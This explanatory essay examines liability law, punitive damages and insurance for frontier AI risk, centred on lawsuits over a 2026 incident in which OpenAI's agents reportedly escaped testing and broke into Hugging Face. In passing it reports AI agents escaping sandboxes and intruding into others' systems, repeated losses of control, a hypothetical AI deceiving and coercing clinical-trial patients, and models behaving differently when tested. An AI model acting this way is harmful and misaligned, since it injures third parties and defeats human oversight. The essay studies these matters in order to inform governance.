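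At least three lawsuits wholly or partly over the July 2026 intrusion have been filed in California's courts, none of them by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first on 29 September. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. LASST alleges that employees or officers did this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

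However, AB 316 does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, but neither company's account suggests that OpenAI's staff knew about the break-in while it was happening. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth, but OpenAI's staff had looked into the June alert, even if they drew the wrong conclusion. A negligence claim would fit these facts much better, but only someone harmed by the break-in could bring one.

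LASST also has to show that it was injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This argument has some legal support, since California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against an insurer. LASST is seeking an injunction (a court order controlling future conduct) and no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

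California's attorney general can sue without showing an injury to his own office. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safeguards. It also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. The complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company's responses to subpoenas contained little that it had not already published.

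*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point is probably true but would be a poor defence to a charge of carelessness, since the tugboat owners were held liable for lacking radios even though carrying them was not standard practice in their industry.

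Four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both past incidents, such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and executives' own warnings about catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for example, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups ask only for an injunction. Their case is the most ambitious and probably the hardest to win, because much of the harm they describe has not happened. It may also discourage executives from sharing such estimates publicly.

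All three suits seek a court order that would work roughly like a regulator's stop order. They can therefore address a danger before it causes serious damage, which a claim for compensation cannot. But a judge has no staff of engineers, and a badly drafted order would change little. For example, LASST's proposed ban on knowingly accessing other people's computers mostly repeats existing law. Engineers could act on an order to isolate hacking tests from the internet and let an inspector check the isolation.

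### Which precautions liability rewards

Negligence law gives a company the strongest reason to take precautions that are cheap and that a court can understand. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, would have raised an alert before the July break-in if the company had been running it. Switching it on would have cost little compared with the damage that hundreds of skilled hacking agents could do, so a court applying Hand's formula could easily find a breach.

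Negligence law does less to encourage alignment research. A developer might spend $50 million to find out why its models cheat, but no expert could tell a court how much this would reduce the chance of a disaster, so a company would rarely be negligent for not doing such research. Strict liability gives companies more reason to do it, because a company that pays for every accident benefits from any reduction in risk, even one it could never prove to a jury. Under either rule, the incentive depends on someone suing successfully.

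Liability also affects what companies write down. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety records protect a careful developer. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records of governance can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. But a record showing that a company knew of a danger and didn't fix it is strong evidence against the company, so a careless one may prefer not to look for dangers. Kierans and colleagues also describe how Japan's nuclear industry encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster. Courts can reduce this temptation by holding missing evidence against the company, as the EU's new directive does, and legislators can require companies to keep the records.

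### Harms that nobody pays for

Some harms are too small for any one person to sue over. If a biased screener costs 50,000 applicants an average of $200 each, the total is $10 million, but no lawyer will take a case worth $200. Group lawsuits can help. In May 2025 a federal judge let applicants over 40 join a collective action claiming that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminated by age. Institutions that bear the indirect costs of a widespread harm have a harder time suing. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over social media's effects on children, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

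Unclear causation can shield a company from liability even when its product is known to do harm. Suppose bad advice from a health chatbot raises the yearly risk of some injury from 10 in 100,000 users to 15. The chatbot caused a third of the injuries, but nobody can tell which ones. Each injured user must normally prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused their injury, and the probability that it did is only one in three. Unless they have better evidence, all 15 lose and the company pays nothing. If the risk had risen to 21 instead, the chatbot would have caused 11 of the 21 injuries, so all 21 users might win. The company would then also pay for the 10 injuries that would have happened anyway.

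For loss of control, the most serious gap in liability is near misses, because developers don't pay for catastrophes that could have happened but didn't. Suppose that one agent escape in 1,000 causes $1 billion of harm and the rest cost their victims $100,000 each. A developer with 80 escapes has created about $88 million of expected harm. But there is a 92% chance that none of the 80 was catastrophic. If none was, the developer owes at most $8 million, and less if some victims never find out who broke in. The developer could reasonably conclude that a better sandbox was not worth $20 million.

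California's computer crime law narrows the gap slightly. A company that proves a violation can recover what it reasonably spent checking whether an intruder altered its systems, even if the intruder altered nothing. Hugging Face could seek that money if it could show that OpenAI acted knowingly. But the sum would reflect the cost of the investigation, not the harm the agents might have done. Damages from a catastrophic escape may be more than the developer can pay.

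## Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it caused, but victims cannot collect more than the company has. To address this problem for AI, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making developers pay for catastrophes they risked as well as harm they caused, and requiring them to carry insurance. Insurers, however, have been removing AI coverage from their ordinary policies for much of 2026.

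### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a developer's agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year.

The general argument, from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), is that a company with limited assets may take on work too dangerous to be worthwhile, and may then do it too carelessly. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

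The choice of liability rule can affect whether a developer takes a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs the developer $9 million a year and halves the risk, which prevents $50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 million without the precaution and $14 million with it, $9 million for the precaution and $5 million in remaining liability, so it would skip the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the developer from liability, so it would spend $9 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. If the precaution cost $20 million, the developer would skip it under either rule, even though the harm prevented would exceed the cost.

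The leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but there is still a limit to the damages they can pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Compensation for those deaths would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher.

### Weil's formula

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes using them to make developers pay for uninsurable catastrophes before they happen. A court would award them when a system causes a smaller harm that reveals the larger risk.

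Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one claimant's award, S:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- N is the expected harm, at the time of training or release, from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.
- C_P is the claimant's ordinary compensation.
- C_T is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
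- E_P is the percentage fall in the uninsurable risk for each 1% by which precautions reduce the claimant's kind of injury. If halving the injury also halves the risk, E_P is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of that figure across all the compensable harms.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. Suppose a reasonable person would have seen a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, N is $1 billion. The system injures 100 patients, each owed $500,000, so C_T is $50 million.

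Half the patients were hurt because the system deceived them, and the other half because it misread laboratory results. Precautions against deception would do much more to prevent a catastrophe than precautions against misreadings, so E_P is 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, and the average is 0.5.

- Each deceived patient: $1 billion × 1/100 × 1.6 = $16 million
- Each patient with misread results: $1 billion × 1/100 × 0.4 = $4 million

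The 100 awards total $1 billion, which is N. If the developer fixed only the laboratory errors, N would fall slightly, and the deceived patients would share nearly all of the new total. The developer therefore saves little by preventing the small harms least related to the large one.

Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually did, which is easy but can undercharge the developer. If the system had only a one in ten chance of hurting those patients, the expected harm was $5 million. Under Weil's estimate, the developer would pay $1 billion one time in ten, an average of $100 million for a $1 billion risk. Putting $5 million into the formula corrects the average but raises the total award to $10 billion, which may again be more than the developer has.

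### Objections and replies

Juries would have to estimate N, and experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. In an interview published as Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering. He argues that their estimates can be rough as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay. He would also give juries evidence from model evaluations. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would, and the sum of the expected harms would be a minimum for N.

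Juries' rough estimates of risk are harmless only if their errors cancel out, which doesn't happen when the estimates differ a thousandfold. If half of all juries put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and half at 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 2,000. A developer whose true risk was 1 in a million would expect to pay about 500 times what it should. The evaluations may not narrow the range much either, since a model that detects a test can behave differently from how it would in use.

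The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more predictable rule, a set formula that would raise punitive damages for each item a case met on a checklist of dangerous features. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts it would limit juries' discretion much.

His better reply is that regulators need even more knowledge, because they must judge both how large a risk is and what developers should do about it. That is a fair point about aligning a model, but it is weaker for simple containment, since a regulator can require an isolated network for hacking tests without estimating N.

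US law is a second obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not ordinary carelessness. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also concedes that no court has based such an award on unrealised risks of this kind. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. The deceived patients' awards are 32 times their compensation. But in 1993 the Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because of what the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim. That defendant had acted in bad faith, and most AI developers could deny doing so.

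Weil does not expect judges to make these changes and would rather have legislatures make them. A statute would give companies advance notice, which might satisfy part of the due process requirement. He admits that when legislatures reform this area of law, they nearly always make it harder to sue.

Weil accepts that the proposal would also work badly if developers expected few small accidents, because it can deter only catastrophes related to smaller, more likely harms. He also worries that companies might train away the visible failures and leave the dangerous ones. He proposes weighting awards by E_P to address this, but the weighting has no effect if a developer eliminates every compensable harm, since no one can then sue.

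A developer can get the same result by hiding its near misses. Weil draws on work by Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, who argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases that never reach court. If only one incident in four is discovered, the developer should pay four times the harm. On average, the developer then pays for all the harm it causes, but admitting an incident also costs it four times as much. Weil's rule therefore needs a duty to report incidents and someone outside the company who can check the logs.

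The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss, close to the sort of case he had in mind. Under his rule, Hugging Face would have had much more reason to sue.

Other scholars, including Markus Anderljung, see liability as a stopgap until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues instead that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. But the version of liability he proposes can't serve even as a stopgap as long as it needs new legislation.

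### What an insurer does

The threat of damages will do little to deter a developer whose managers don't believe a catastrophe could happen. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has to approve the risk.

Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover for harm its agents do to others. The insurer first assesses the risk, using test results, past incidents and a description of the sandbox. It then sets conditions, perhaps that hacking tests run on an isolated network and that someone can stop them at any hour. If it puts the chance of a full loss at 1 in 500 a year, the expected loss is $2 million a year, and it might charge $5 million to cover that loss, its expenses and the cost of holding enough capital to pay claims. During the year, it can inspect the developer to check that the conditions are met. After an accident, it investigates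 and pays valid claims up to the limit, but it may refuse to pay if the developer broke a condition.

If better isolation halves the risk, the insurer's expected loss falls by $1 million and the insurer can reduce the premium. The developer then benefits from its precautions every year, even if it never has an accident.

Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot observe how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less, because its own $200 million is no longer at stake. Shavell concludes that in such cases it may be better to require companies to hold a minimum of assets. Insurers find equipment easier to check than behaviour. An inspector can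 confirm that a test network has no route to the internet, but it is much harder to know whether staff will halt a test after an alert. OpenAI's staff failed to do so in June 2026.

The amount of cover available is also limited. Weil told Filan that the largest policies cover around $10 billion. If the developer worth $10 billion bought that much at a fair price, it would pay a $10 million premium and still risk losing its own $10 billion. Its expected cost would double to $20 million, a fifth of the $100 million expected harm.

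### The nuclear precedent

The US Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when utilities did not want to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them. Insurers had almost no accidents to learn from and would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and had the government cover the next $500 million.

Private companies now fund the whole scheme, up to a limit. The sums below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

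| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The owners pay the second layer only after an accident at any plant has used up the first, so each has a financial reason to care about safety at the other plants. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. After a severe release, the owners also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

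The first layer is cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. That is 0.22% of the cover, so insurers must expect a full loss at a given site no more than about once in 450 years.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No US accident has required payments from the second layer.

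Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a comparable accident at three reactors on one American site, the cap would be $47.8 billion. As with Shavell's utility, liability gives owners no reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

Frontier developers could copy the shared layer of the nuclear scheme. If six companies had to split a $15 billion bill equally after an accident, each would owe $2.5 billion, which the largest could pay. Each company would also have a reason to complain about a competitor's poor sandbox. But the nuclear scheme mainly compensates victims. As Weil points out, the United States relies on detailed safety regulation to prevent nuclear accidents, and frontier AI has no comparable regulation.

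### Insurers withdraw from AI

Because the Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents, every ordinary property and liability policy in the United States excludes them. Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI too, but no similar scheme replaces that cover, so AI developers' customers may be left without it.

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that most American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for the general liability policies that businesses buy. According to a summary by the law firm Fenwick, the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of, or attributable to, generative AI". A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. Independent Agent's *Verisk to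 Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including code, and so would include a coding agent.

Insurers adopted the forms quickly. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August, and found no replacement product approved by state regulators. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most businesses have not checked theirs. Many other policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warns that this could lead to disputed claims.

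Specialist cover exists. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that cover companies if their AI tools underperform. Armilla tests a tool first, so a chatbot's later drop in accuracy from 95% to 85% could support a claim. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents to companies that pass an audit against its own framework. Fenwick compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded the risk from general policies and then sold separate cover for it.

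These policies suit a hiring tool or a customer-service agent much better than an escaped research model. The amounts of cover developers have also look small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower.

Insurance might also not cover the punitive damages Weil proposes. California and New York do not let insurers pay punitive damages, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new standard exclusion that insurers can use in other states. An insurer that does not pay these damages would have no financial stake in the uninsurable risk they are meant to represent.

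### Proposals to make cover compulsory

California already requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later abandoned.

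Weil's version targets frontier developers. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before release. He was still advocating this in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026). He would combine it with licensing. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could go ahead if an insurer sold it that much cover at a price it could afford.

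Compulsory insurance would spare the regulator a yes-or-no decision, but only if insurers were willing to sell the cover. At present, requiring $100 billion of cover would amount to a ban. A government that wants a ban should adopt one openly rather than leave the decision to underwriters.

### Pricing a loss that has not happened

Suppose six developers have each run powerful agents for three years, or 18 company-years in total, without causing a $1 billion loss. The calculation used for a safety test with no failures shows that this record is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 15% per company. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $150 million a year.

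Near misses narrow the range of an insurer's estimates a little. After 2026, an insurer can estimate how often agents escape from tests and what an ordinary break-in costs the victim, but not what fraction of escapes would turn into catastrophes. Security checklists from cyber insurance may not help much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to underwriters, so she has an interest in the claim, but the agents in the July incident did get into Hugging Face partly with valid credentials that users had left exposed.

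AI losses may also happen at the same time. Car insurers can rely on most of their customers not crashing on the same day, but one faulty update to a popular model could cause losses for every company that uses it. If 5,000 of those companies had $10 million policies with the same insurer, it could owe $50 billion at once. An insurer that cannot pay its claims has the same weak incentive to prevent harm as a developer in that position.

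Insurers can nonetheless cover the least severe loss of control, in which people contain the escape fairly easily. They could start as the nuclear insurers did, by pooling a modest amount of cover, charging a cautious premium based on a guess, and returning part of it after ten years if claims were low. A $500 million policy would have been more than enough for the Hugging Face break-in. Such a policy would do little to make a developer bear the cost of a $100 billion disaster, but it would give an outside insurer a financial reason to inspect the sandbox before a test began.
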